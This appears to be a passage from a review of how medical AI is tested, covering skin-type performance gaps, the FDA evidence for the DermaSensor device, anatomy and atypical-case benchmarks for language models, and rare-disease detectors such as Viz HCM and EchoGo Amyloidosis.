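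Later evidence suggests that the gap persists on average. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) pooled six studies that gave results by skin type. The AUC was 0.89 for types I–III and 0.82 for types IV–VI, a gap about as large as the one between specialist clinics (0.90) and smartphone use (0.81).

Results for newer models vary with the test. *DermINO* (2025) reports that its model, also called DermINO, has stable accuracy across all six skin types on images from dermatology atlases. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that its vision-language model scored 7.1% on types V and VI in Diverse Dermatology Images, compared with 1.4% for an older model. A score of 7.1% is still too low to be of use to these patients, though the paper presents it as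 a five-fold improvement.

#### Skin colour or disease?

The effects of skin type and disease on a model's performance are hard to separate. Most training collections consist largely of moles and cancers on pale skin, while a clinic whose patients mostly have dark skin may see far more eczema and infections. A model that fails there could be failing because of the skin colour, the diseases or both.

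In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) tested a Google model on 2,500 cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. The model counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among its first three suggestions. Its errors were associated with certain categories of disease but not with demographic factors. When the researchers resampled the cases to match the mix of diseases in the training data, accuracy on photographs taken by clinicians rose from 74% to 84%. Extra training on rarer conditions produced a similar improvement without resampling.

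This is good evidence that the mix of diseases matters. It is weak evidence that skin type does not, because only 63 cases were of type V or VI, and the confidence interval for an accuracy of 73% on that many cases runs from about 61% to 82%. The analysis also adjusted for disease, so it measured the effect of skin type among patients with similar conditions. If dark-skinned patients more often have the conditions that the model gets wrong, the model will still be wrong more often for them.

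Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to measure the two effects separately. They trained a simple classifier on the features from each of four unmodified image models. They measured how far accuracy fell from cancer images to images of mostly non-cancerous conditions, such as eczema and infections, and compared that drop with the largest accuracy gap between skin-type groups on Diverse Dermatology Images. The scores are balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers in each category, averaged so that every category counts equally.

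| Model | Cancer images | Other conditions | Drop | Largest gap between skin types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on skin cancer | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP (dermatology) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| MONET (dermatology) | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 (general images) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Kunwor and colleagues conclude that disease matters more than skin tone for every model. The table supports this clearly only for the model trained on cancer. For DINOv3, the gap between skin types is larger than the drop.

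The columns also use different scales. The skin-type test had two possible answers, so guessing would score 0.5, while the other tests had seven or eight categories, so guessing would score 0.14 or less. If we rescale every score so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the cancer-trained model has a drop of 0.49 and a skin-type gap of 0.28. DermLIP has a drop of 0.20 and a gap of 0.28, so its skin-type gap becomes the larger of the two.

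The gaps between skin types are unreliable because each group had only 55 to 77 test images. With so few images, some gap would appear by chance even if a model performed equally well on all skin types. One model did worst on the lightest group and another on the darkest, as would tend to happen by chance. These data don't show which effect is larger for most models.

#### What narrows the gap

Either explanation is a reason to collect more varied data. In the experiments by Kunwor and colleagues, DermLIP scored 0.41 on the unfamiliar conditions when given ten labelled examples per category, while the cancer-trained model scored only 0.19. A clinic with few labelled images would therefore do better to start from a model with broad dermatology training.

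Shah and colleagues trained separate models for skin types I–II, III–IV and V–VI, and these models generally performed better than one trained on a balanced mixture. Using separate models in a clinic would require someone to record each patient's skin type correctly. Each model would also need its own test cases, which are very hard to find for melanoma in types V and VI.

### DermaSensor's evidence

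DermaSensor shows how few cases a regulator may have to work with. This handheld spectroscopy device is meant to help doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient aged 40 or over with a suspicious skin lesion. The doctor touches the tip to the lesion, and the device displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", with a score from 1 to 10 for the second result. The FDA's *Product Classification* calls this type of product a "second-read device" because the doctor has already judged the lesion suspicious. The FDA authorised DermaSensor through the De Novo route in January 2024.

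The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, describes the main study. Thirty primary care doctors at 22 sites in the United States and Australia enrolled 1,005 people with 1,579 suspicious lesions. They scanned each lesion without seeing the result and then took a biopsy. Two to five specialist pathologists settled each diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Lesions | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
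| Basal cell carcinoma | 90 | 88 | 97.8% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 86 | 84 | 97.7% |
| Severely atypical mole | 19 | 18 | 94.7% |
| Melanoma | 29 | 24 | 82.8% |
| All high-risk lesions | 224 | 214 | 95.5% |
| Benign lesions | 1,355 | 1,074 | 79.3% |

The overall sensitivity of 95.5% mostly reflects results for the two carcinomas, which are much less likely than melanoma to kill. Melanomas made up 13% of the high-risk lesions but half of the misses. Specificity was 20.7%, so the device flagged about four in five benign lesions, and it flagged nearly the same share of melanomas. The doctors' own sensitivity for high-risk lesions was 83.0%, and their specificity was 54.2%.

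The melanoma result is uncertain, with an interval from 64% to 94%. A second study, at ten dermatology centres, was more favourable. The device flagged 96% of melanomas and 67% of benign lesions, according to DermaSensor.

#### Ten of twelve

The main study included 12 melanomas or severely atypical moles in skin types IV to VI. The device flagged 10 (83%), and the doctors identified 8 (67%) without it. The FDA's summary describes all 12 as melanomas, but they come from a table that counts both diagnoses together, so there were probably fewer actual melanomas. Only 10 of the 12 lesions were in people aged 40 or over, the age group the device is intended for, and it flagged 9 of those.

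The exact 95% confidence interval for 10 of 12 is 52% to 98%. The device is therefore unlikely to miss more than half of these lesions, but it could miss almost none or nearly half.

Even catching 10 of 12 may not mean much, because the device flags so many lesions. In the same analysis, it flagged 236 of 321 benign lesions (74%) in types IV to VI. A device that flagged lesions at random at that rate would have about a 35% chance of catching at least 10 of the 12.

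The comparison with doctors is no more reliable. In the best case for the device, it flagged all eight lesions that the doctors identified and two more. If the device and the doctors were equally accurate and disagreed on only two lesions, the device would be right about both lesions a quarter of the time by chance.

For all cancers combined, DermaSensor reports a sensitivity of 96.5% in skin types I–III (6 of 173 missed) and 92.2% in types IV–VI (4 of 51 missed), and calls the results "similar". The false-negative rate was about twice as high in the darker group. The confidence intervals overlap and the difference may be due to chance, but the intervals are also consistent with a much larger difference. About three-quarters of the 51 lesions were carcinomas, so the 92.2% figure is weak evidence of sensitivity to melanoma.

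#### Who the participants were

The study had 128 participants (12.7%) with Fitzpatrick skin type V or VI. Of all 1,005 participants, 976 (97.1%) described themselves as White and only seven as Black. Just 29 people gave an answer other than White, so at least 99 of the 128 must have been White. Many of them presumably had olive or light brown skin that tans easily. An instrument reading would have shown how many of the 128 had dark skin, which the Fitzpatrick scale can't do.

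Darker skin was even scarcer in the training data. Of the 700 people in the training set whose skin type was known, eight had type V and three had type VI. The tuning set, which developers use to adjust an algorithm after its initial training, had 54 people with type V and 16 with type VI. Those examples help developers choose a threshold, but the algorithm had learned what cancer looks like almost entirely from lighter skin.

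#### When doctors saw the device's result

In a separate study, 77 primary care doctors looked at pictures of lesions, decided whether to refer each patient, then saw the device's result and decided again. Their sensitivity for melanoma, again including severely atypical moles, rose from 68.8% to 75.4%, but for skin type IV it fell from 72.7% to 57.8%.

Type IV had only two such lesions. The 77 doctors judged both, and correct referrals fell from 112 to 89 out of 154 decisions. The most likely explanation is that the device displayed "Monitor" for one of the lesions and some doctors believed it. A wrong "Monitor" could have the same effect for any skin type, and two lesions are too few to show that the device generally harms patients with type IV skin.

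Type V had three lesions, on which sensitivity rose from 45.5% to 48.1%. For types IV and V combined, sensitivity fell from 56% to 52%, and among patients aged 40 or over, it fell from 65% to 62%. The study included no type VI lesions. The FDA's summary nevertheless states that the device improved doctors' performance for patients aged 40 and over with types I to VI. The study supports that claim for types I to III, but not for types IV to VI as a group.

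### The sites and cancers left out

The main study excluded lesions on the palms and soles, under the nails, on mucosal surfaces such as the lips and genitals, near the eye, and on scars. It excluded them because the tip must lie flat on intact skin, and because the skin of the palms and soles is so thick that it probably scatters light differently.

Excluding lesions on the palms, on the soles and under the nails also removes a large share of melanomas in people with dark skin. Acral lentiginous melanoma typically starts at these sites. In US cancer registry data for 1986 to 2005, it made up about 36% of melanomas in Black patients, 18% in Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 1% in non-Hispanic white patients. Other types can also start there, so the study would probably have excluded a somewhat higher share.

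Suppose 100 Black patients have melanoma, 36 of them at an excluded site, where the device may not be used. If the device finds 10 of every 12 melanomas among the other 64 patients, it finds about 53 of the 100. For non-Hispanic white patients, the exclusion would remove only about one melanoma in 100. Comparing sensitivity between skin types at the permitted sites does not measure this difference, because it leaves out the excluded patients in both groups.

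The exclusions also worsened the shortage of cases. The FDA's summary attributes the predominance of White, lighter-skinned participants to higher rates of skin cancer in these groups, "particularly considering" that the study left out palms, soles and nails. A study that included those sites would have found more melanomas among patients with dark skin.

No one has tested the device on rare skin cancers either. One example is dermatofibrosarcoma protuberans, a slow-growing tumour that affects about four people in a million each year and is more common in Black people than in white people. According to the labelling, doctors should not use the device on lesions that suggest a cancer other than the three common ones. This rule is much harder to follow than the one about sites such as the sole of the foot, which any doctor can recognise. It requires primary care doctors to recognise signs of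 a rare skin cancer, and those who could do so would have little need for the device.

The labelling lists the excluded sites under warnings and precautions, saying that safety and effectiveness "have not been established". It lists no known contraindications (situations where doctors must not use a device). This is accurate, since nobody has shown that the device fails on the sole of a foot, but a doctor who reads only the contraindications will not learn that nobody has tested it there.

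### The FDA's reasoning and its critics

The FDA accepted the small number of cases in types IV to VI partly because melanoma is uncommon in these patients. It compared the device with unaided doctors, the realistic alternative in primary care, and described the result of 10 against 8 as "suggestive of a margin of safety". It also considered a missed cancer much worse than an unnecessary referral. The labelling includes a warning that there is less data on melanoma in types IV to VI, and that doctors should base referral of suspicious pigmented lesions in these patients mainly on clinical concern. The FDA also required the manufacturer to run a further study after release (The Hospitalist, 2024).

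A good argument for this approach is that waiting for enough evidence on skin types IV to VI could have kept a useful device from everyone else for years. The main study found 12 relevant lesions in those types among 1,005 participants. At that rate, a study would need about 11,600 participants to reach the 139 cases that give a reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity. Stored photographs would not help, because a spectroscopy device needs the patient to be present. Cases are also scarce after release. A British system called DERM assessed 159 lesions in patients of types V and VI, and *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* lists one basal cell carcinoma among those with a final diagnosis.

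DermaSensor's study also improved on those of earlier products. *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* (Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert, 2024) lists two melanoma devices for dermatologists that the FDA had approved before DermaSensor, MelaFind and Nevisense. Skin types V and VI accounted for 9 of 1,631 lesions in MelaFind's study and 29 of 2,416 in Nevisense's.

Venkatesh and colleagues welcome the follow-up requirement but argue that this kind of evidence should ideally come before release. The dermatologist Adewole Adamson was more critical, saying, according to Healio, that the data behind the authorisation included only white patients. In fact, 29 participants did not describe themselves as White, but only seven participants were Black, so his underlying objection stands.

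In July 2022, the FDA's advisory panel on skin-lesion devices unanimously supported including patients of all skin types in studies. According to the minutes (FDA, 2022), the panel would allow a study to go ahead without every skin type if necessary, but worried that companies might then lose the motivation to collect data from people with darker skin. Some members wanted the FDA to require studies after a device's release.

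The FDA's comparison with doctors is also hard to square with its warning to them. The result of 10 against 8 is not very reassuring unless it shows that the device was better than doctors at finding these lesions, and in that case there would be little reason to tell doctors to rely mainly on their own judgement. The warning makes most sense if it means that a doctor who is worried about a lesion should refer the patient even when the device displays "Monitor". The device could then add referrals but not prevent them, which would protect patients from the kind of error that probably occurred with type IV.

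That rule works only if doctors follow it, and the labelling could make the reason for it clearer. The phrase "less data is available" could describe 12 cases or 500. Doctors would learn far more from reading that the device flagged 10 of 12 such lesions, and that nobody has tested it on palms, soles or nails. For the next study, the manufacturer could recruit from clinics that treat many people with dark skin, measure skin colour with an instrument, and test the device separately on palms and soles.

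## Testing on unusual anatomy and atypical presentations

A patient may have a disease in an unusual place, such as a melanoma on the sole of the foot, organs that differ in shape, number or position, or uncommon symptoms of a common disease. Clinical AI can get these cases wrong by giving the answer that would be right for almost everyone else. Testers can detect this error with a matched-pair test, in which they ask the same question about an ordinary case and an unusual one.

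### How a matched-pair test works

About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined at the lower end. Suppose a program answers "two separate kidneys" for every scan. In a random sample of patients, horseshoe kidneys would lower its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. On 100 pairs of scans, each with one ordinary scan and one showing a horseshoe kidney, it would get every ordinary scan right and every horseshoe kidney wrong.

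Testers include ordinary scans because a low score on unusual scans alone could mean that the model misunderstood the question or couldn't handle that type of image. A good score on the ordinary scans makes those explanations unlikely. Testers then examine the wrong answers and calculate the bias rate, which is the share of unusual cases for which the model gives the usual answer. A model that is guessing gives a mixture of wrong answers, while one that relies on what is normal mostly gives the usual answer, which a busy doctor is least likely to question.

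Testers should publish the results pair by pair. Suppose a model is right about both cases in 60 of 100 pairs, only the ordinary case in 25, only the unusual case in 5, and neither in 10. Accuracy falls from 85% to 65%. If b is the 25, c is the 5 and n is the number of pairs, the 95% interval for the fall is approximately

(b − c)/n ± 1.96√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

or 10 to 30 percentage points.

When a test compares scans from two patients to measure the effect of anatomy, the patients need to be well matched, because differences in age, illness or scanner could also affect the result. Editing a written case changes fewer things, but it can describe a patient who could not exist.

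### Unusual anatomy: AdversarialAnatomyBench

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdversarialAnatomyBench, a test with 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 of ordinary anatomy, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound images and photographs. Its 34 questions are simple, such as how many kidneys there are or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. Most should not require specialist knowledge, so errors mainly reflect a failure to recognise what is in the image.

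Researchers tested three medical students and 25 vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The models' mean accuracy was 71% on ordinary anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy.

| | Accuracy, ordinary anatomy | Accuracy, unusual anatomy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91% | 83% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 44% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 40% | 50% |
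| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 26% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87% | 18% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44% | 37% | 41% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 43% | 11% | 36% |

A program that ignored the images and always gave the usual answer would score about 50% over all 200. The 25 models also averaged about 50%, so even when they were right about ordinary anatomy, they may often have assumed the answer instead of reading it from the image. *Your other Left!* (2025) reports that vision-language models fail to identify relative positions in medical images, but a model with that weakness can still give the heart's position correctly for almost everyone by answering "left".

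The fall in accuracy can be misleading if read without the other columns. Gemma 3 4B had the smallest fall, 7 points, because it was already poor at ordinary anatomy. GPT-5 got 56 of the 100 unusual images wrong, and in about 49 of those it gave the usual answer. Lingshu-7B made more errors, but fewer than half of them were the usual answer.

When the two kidneys were fused into one, the models reported two kidneys 96% of the time. They reported five fingers in 74% of cases with extra fingers, and two ureters (the tubes from the kidneys to the bladder) in 84% of cases with a duplicated ureter.

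#### Is it wrong to assume the usual?

Two separate kidneys is a sensible expectation, and usually the best guess when a scan is blurred. The odds against a horseshoe kidney are 499 to 1, so even if a scan shows a feature 100 times more common in horseshoe kidneys than in ordinary ones, the probability of a horseshoe kidney is only 17%. The test is therefore fair only if its images are clear enough to overcome such odds, and the students' 83% suggests that most of them are.

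The students may have had an advantage, though. After a few images they could have noticed that many were strange, while the models received each image separately. In another experiment, the researchers gave eight models a similar hint by telling them that the image might show a rare case or non-standard anatomy. Seven improved on the unusual images, by 4 to 14 points, and one got worse by 6. Even a gain of 14 points would leave GPT-5 at 58%, so the students' advantage explains only part of the gap.

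#### What else the researchers tried

Larger models did hardly any better on unusual anatomy. The smallest version of Qwen3-VL, with 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 25.0%, and the largest, with 235 billion, scored 25.9%. Mayer and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet could reason before answering. Each model's scores on unusual anatomy differed by only 1 to 4 points between settings, and more reasoning did not consistently help.

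The models also did not flag the cases they were likely to get wrong, so a hospital could not rely on them to decline difficult ones. When the researchers allowed "unsure" as an answer, the models gave it for 2.5% of the unusual images and 3.1% of the ordinary ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick never gave it.

The researchers also asked two models to draw a box around each structure instead of stating a number. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the correct number of boxes for 84% of ordinary images and 10% of unusual ones, so the problem was not confined to how the model phrased its answer.

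When the researchers worded the prompt to falsely suggest unusual anatomy, the models did badly on the ordinary images instead. This suggests that a mistaken referral note could cause a model to misread a clear scan.

The ordinary cases were especially useful in the questions about treatment rather than anatomy. In a small set of questions about clinical decisions, three models did much better on patients with unusual anatomy than on ordinary patients. Their written reasoning suggested that they had favoured the more cautious option, which happened to be right for the unusual patients and wrong for the others. If the test had included only unusual patients, the models would have appeared to be good at making decisions about unusual anatomy.

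#### How far the results go

Each question has few images, and only four images show reversed hearts. GPT-5 scored zero on 16 of the 34 anatomical variants. Its drop in accuracy grows from 36 points to 46 when every variant counts equally, so the size of the drop depends on which variants the researchers happened to find.

The published 95% interval for GPT-5's accuracy on unusual anatomy, 38% to 50%, is also too narrow, because the researchers resampled the images within each question. If a model gets every image for a question wrong, every resample of that question also scores zero, as though there were no uncertainty. A Wilson interval for 44 correct out of 100 runs from 35% to 54%, which is still far below the students' score.

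The general-purpose models in the study all date from 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do. Hospitals can run the same test on a newer model, but its developers may have trained it on the images, which all come from public sources. Mayer and colleagues note that errors on these simple questions do not directly show that models give worse clinical answers for patients with unusual anatomy.

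### Matched pairs for purpose-built software

Mayer and colleagues do not extend their findings to conventional software built to detect or outline one thing. Such software is not trained on text that repeatedly describes people as having two kidneys, but it can still learn from its training images what a chest normally looks like.

Some comparisons described earlier suggest that clinical AI has similar problems. Most adult-trained imaging systems did worse on children, and the pneumothorax model in the hidden-stratification study did much worse on patients without a chest drain. But the patients in those comparisons also differed in other ways. A child's lung nodule may be smaller than an adult's, and a patient with a drain may have had a larger pneumothorax.

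Testers can make much closer matches for some kinds of anatomy. A chest X-ray flipped from left to right looks much like one from a person whose organs are fully reversed. Testers can flip every X-ray in an existing test set, correct the "L" and "R" markers, and run the software again. If sensitivity falls, the orientation is almost certainly the cause. Testers also don't have to search for patients with reversed organs, who make up one in 10,000 of the population. Passing this test is weaker evidence than passing on real patients, because some people with reversed organs also have an inherited disease that damages the airways, and flipping a healthy person's X-ray cannot reproduce that damage.

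The best way to test how surgery or an implant affects an AI's performance is often to compare scans of the same patient from before and after the operation. Someone with a pacemaker, a metal rod in the spine or a missing lung may have an earlier scan. Testers can compare the AI's false alarms on the two scans, after checking that nothing else important has changed. Comparing sensitivity this way is harder, because few patients have the same disease on both dates.

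Children need a looser match, with adults who have the same disease at a similar severity and were examined on the same type of machine. Testers should also report results by age band, since a newborn differs more from a sixteen-year-old than a sixteen-year-old does from an adult.

### Written cases in which the usual answer is wrong

Language models that diagnose from written descriptions can make the same error. Psychologists use the term Einstellung effect for sticking to a familiar solution when the problem requires a different one. Researchers test for it by changing a detail in a familiar case so that the familiar answer becomes wrong.

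#### mARC

Models improved rapidly on one such test during 2025. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) tested models on mARC, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions. Each question includes a cue that suggests a standard response and information that makes that response wrong. In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more information. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 75%, while five physicians averaged 66%.

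The best models had scored much lower a year earlier. *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (2025) introduced the test and reported results for models available by December 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50% and o1 scored 48%. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues concluded that language models did poorly compared with physicians. By the end of 2025, that was no longer true of the best models.

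It is less clear whether those models are better than physicians. The interval for the five physicians runs from 55% to 75%, and Shidara and colleagues found no significant difference between them and the four leading models. The interval for Claude, 74% to 76%, seems to reflect only variation between repeated runs on the same questions. A Wilson interval for 75 correct answers out of 100 is wider, at 66% to 82%. The questions have also been public since February 2025, so some of the newer models may have been trained on them.

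The physicians averaged 36% on the 20 questions that most of them got wrong. Claude was consistently right on 55% of these questions and consistently wrong on 25%. The researchers picked these questions because physicians had missed them, so the physicians were bound to do badly. The result still shows that the model and the physicians often make different mistakes, so one could catch some of the other's.

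#### MedEinst

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test with 5,383 pairs of written cases covering 49 diseases. They started from simulated patient records and used a language model to replace the details that pointed to the original diagnosis with details that pointed to a competing one, leaving the rest of the case unchanged. They then counted how often a model that had diagnosed the original case correctly repeated that diagnosis for the altered one.

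| Model | Original case right | Both cases right | Kept the old diagnosis* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-32B with evidence checks | 69.5% | 24.2% | 33.8% |

*As a share of the pairs in which the model got the original case right.

GPT-5 correctly diagnosed the original case in about 54 of every 100 pairs. On the second case in those 54 pairs, it kept the old diagnosis in 28, changed to the right one in 16, and gave some other wrong diagnosis in 10. In over 35% of the errors, its reasoning left out the decisive symptom.

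Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more prone to this error because they have learned common patterns so well. The table only partly supports this. GPT-5 kept the old diagnosis more often than Claude, but it also got both cases right more often than any other model tested on its own. The figures in the last column are based on different sets of cases, since each includes only the pairs whose original case that model solved.

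The original cases were also less typical than the design suggests, because Chen and colleagues kept only records in which the probabilities of the two leading diagnoses differed by less than half a percentage point. This helps explain why the best models got only about half of the original cases right. The test therefore mostly measures how well models distinguish between two closely matched diseases, which is harder than noticing that a textbook case has changed.

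The last row shows a partial remedy. The researchers had Qwen3-32B list the patient's findings, look up what distinguishes the candidate diseases, and mark down any disease whose expected signs were missing. This raised the share of pairs with both cases right from 11.9% to 19.9%. The share rose to 24.2% when the model could also use solved training cases, though those cases came from the same source as the test and covered the same diseases.

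#### Changing only the answers

Researchers can also keep the patient's case the same and change the answer options. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes a study in which Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in 68 exam questions with "none of the other answers". Some models' accuracy fell from about 80% to 42%, while models designed to reason step by step lost much less. This suggests some models had relied on recognising a familiar answer. It is weaker evidence about atypical presentations, because the patients' symptoms did not change.

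### How new information should change a diagnosis

Few symptoms settle a diagnosis on their own. A script concordance test measures how well someone adjusts to partial evidence. A question might describe a doctor who suspects that a breathless patient has a blood clot in the lung, then learns that the patient has no chest pain. The test-taker rates how this changes the likelihood of a clot, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely).

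*Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* explains that the score depends on agreement with a panel of experts rather than on a single correct answer. Usually the panel's most popular rating earns full credit, and other ratings earn partial credit in proportion to how many experts chose them. If six of ten experts chose −1, three chose 0 and one chose −2, these ratings would earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points.

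McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 of these questions from ten collections and first described the results in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*. They compared models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists). According to PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, the published version covered ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. Models that reason before answering matched or beat students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. All these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

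*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that models lost points by choosing −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. This is dangerous for patients with atypical presentations. When someone has a heart attack without chest pain, the missing symptom should count as only modest evidence against a heart attack, and a model that answers −2 has nearly dismissed the right diagnosis. In mARC and MedEinst, models made the opposite error of giving too little weight to a decisive detail. Training a model to react more strongly to surprising details could therefore improve its results on those two tests and worsen them on this one.

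The models may have lost some points because of how they used the scale. If experts prefer moderate ratings, a model that gives stronger ones will score badly even if it agrees with them about the direction of every change. Testers can check for this by counting how often a model gets the direction wrong.

Later models also had trouble with incomplete information. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study in which researchers revealed 29 cases to 21 models in stages. The tests ran from January to December 2025 and included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. The models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an adequate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. That list is especially important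 when a disease presents atypically, because a doctor has to think of the disease before ordering the test that confirms it.

### Do altered cases resemble real patients?

Some test questions describe patients no doctor will meet. One mARC question concerns a 40-year-old with "Nobrain syndrome", who has no brain, eyes or limbs and takes blood thinners. The tempting answers include a CT scan for bleeding in the brain, but the correct one is to obtain more history. Another question describes a patient who has lived all his life on a space station. These questions test whether a model detects a contradiction.

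Other questions are debatable. One describes a boy with a very low blood pressure reading who was born without a left arm and has lost his right arm below the elbow. The model o1 wanted to repeat the measurement on his forehead, which is absurd. But both o1 and the researchers treated the first reading as unreliable, even though the boy still had his upper right arm, where a cuff can normally go. A majority of three physician reviewers had to consider each question reasonable for a new medical graduate. The five physicians who took the test still got a third of the questions wrong, so part of the difficulty may come from confusing questions.

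The MedEinst cases are more realistic. An altered case has the decisive signs of one disease and much of the background of another, as many atypical presentations do. Four physicians examined 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96% of them valid. Their review shows that the cases are plausible, but it doesn't measure how often such patients occur. Real atypical cases also often lack the decisive sign, whereas every altered case contains one.

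Even realistic test cases are tidier than a patient's record. An article in JMIR, a medical journal, warns that tests can overstate performance because clinicians have cleaned up the cases beforehand. In a real record, the decisive detail may be buried among old prescriptions and copied notes, or missing because nobody asked the patient.

A better test would use pairs of real patients. For each person with a confirmed heart attack but no chest pain, testers would find someone of similar age and sex at the same hospital who had a heart attack with chest pain. They would give the model only what the doctor knew at the first visit and compare its diagnosis with the doctor's. They would also need patients without chest pain who were not having a heart attack, because otherwise a model that suspected a heart attack in everyone would get a perfect score.

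Such a test would still miss patients whose heart attack nobody diagnosed. Testers can find some of them by tracking everyone who went home from the emergency department and checking who returned with heart damage or died in the following weeks.

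## Testing systems that diagnose rare diseases

Some AI systems look for one uncommon disease in a routine test, such as an electrocardiogram. Others use a patient's symptoms, genetic data, scans or facial photographs to rank the diseases the patient might have. Once testers have enough cases, they can evaluate a single-disease detector much like any other diagnostic software. A ranking system may cover thousands of diseases, most with only one or two patients in the test, so its results are much harder to interpret.

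### Looking for one uncommon disease

Viz HCM analyses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that affects about one person in 500. EchoGo Amyloidosis analyses an ultrasound video of the heart for cardiac amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart muscle. It is for people aged 65 or over with heart failure, about 2.2% of whom have the disease. The results below come from the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* and its clearance summary for EchoGo (FDA, 2024).

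| | Viz HCM | EchoGo Amyloidosis |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease in the test | 291 | 415 |
| People without it | 2,905 | 749 |
| Sensitivity | 68.4% | 84.5% |
| Specificity | 99.1% | 89.7% |
| Positive predictive value at real prevalence | 13.7% | 15.6% |
| False alarms per true alarm | 6.3 | 5.4 |

EchoGo's positive predictive value was 82.7% in the test set, where over a third of patients had the disease. Viz HCM has far higher specificity, but the disease it detects is so much rarer that the two products have a similar share of false alarms. Among 10,000 adults, Viz HCM would find about 14 of the 20 who have the disease and raise 86 false alarms.

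The FDA accepted this because follow-up testing carries little risk and the disease is hard to diagnose. It also wrote that Viz HCM's specificity was "sufficiently high to address the risk of false negatives", which makes no sense because specificity describes only people without the disease. The six missed patients are protected instead by their ordinary care, which continues, and by labelling that tells doctors not to rule out the disease when the software raises no alarm.

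#### Where the cases and controls came from

The manufacturer of Viz HCM used diagnosis codes to pick patients from three Massachusetts hospitals. One cardiologist then checked each patient's chart and any heart scans, and a second cardiologist rechecked 60 of the 3,196 patients. Patients whose charts never mentioned hypertrophic cardiomyopathy could count as disease-free even if nobody had scanned their hearts. If one in 500 of these controls had the disease undiagnosed, about six people would be mislabeled, too few to change the specificity much.

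A bigger concern is that doctors had already diagnosed all 291 cases, while the software is meant to find undiagnosed patients, whose ECGs may show the disease less clearly. Sensitivity was 74% and 70% at the two Boston-area hospitals and 58% at the one in Salem. The Boston hospitals may attract patients with more advanced disease, which could explain the gap, though part of it could be due to chance.

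In the EchoGo test, women made up 19% of the cases and 53% of the controls, and the sites outside the United States supplied cases but no controls. The software also gave no answer for 14% of patients, whom the headline results leave out. It found 310 of all 415 cases, or 74.7%. (The summary gives 72.8% for this figure, which does not match its own counts.)

#### Look-alike diseases

High blood pressure and a narrowed aortic valve can thicken the heart muscle, as hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM) does, so a fair test of software that detects HCM needs controls with those conditions. Viz HCM's developers included look-alike conditions in the training data. The FDA summary mentions an analysis of the test results by other heart conditions but gives no figures, so doctors cannot tell from it how often the software mistakes those conditions for HCM.

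EchoGo's summary is more informative. Specificity was 91% in patients with high blood pressure and 89% in those with a narrowed aortic valve, close to the overall figure, but fell to 84% in patients whose heart's back wall was more than 16 mm thick. The more serious weakness is low sensitivity in patients with thin walls. It was 50% when the back wall was 8–10 mm thick, with an interval from 28% to 74%, compared with 94% when the wall was over 16 mm. Doctors are also likely to overlook amyloidosis without obvious thickening, which is an atypical presentation.

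A competing product, Us2.ca, is only for adults whose heart walls are at least 12 mm thick, according to Innolitics. Everyone in that population who doesn't have amyloidosis has another reason for a thick wall, so the controls in a test that follows the intended use will have hearts that resemble those of patients with amyloidosis. The restriction also means the product cannot help patients with thinner walls.

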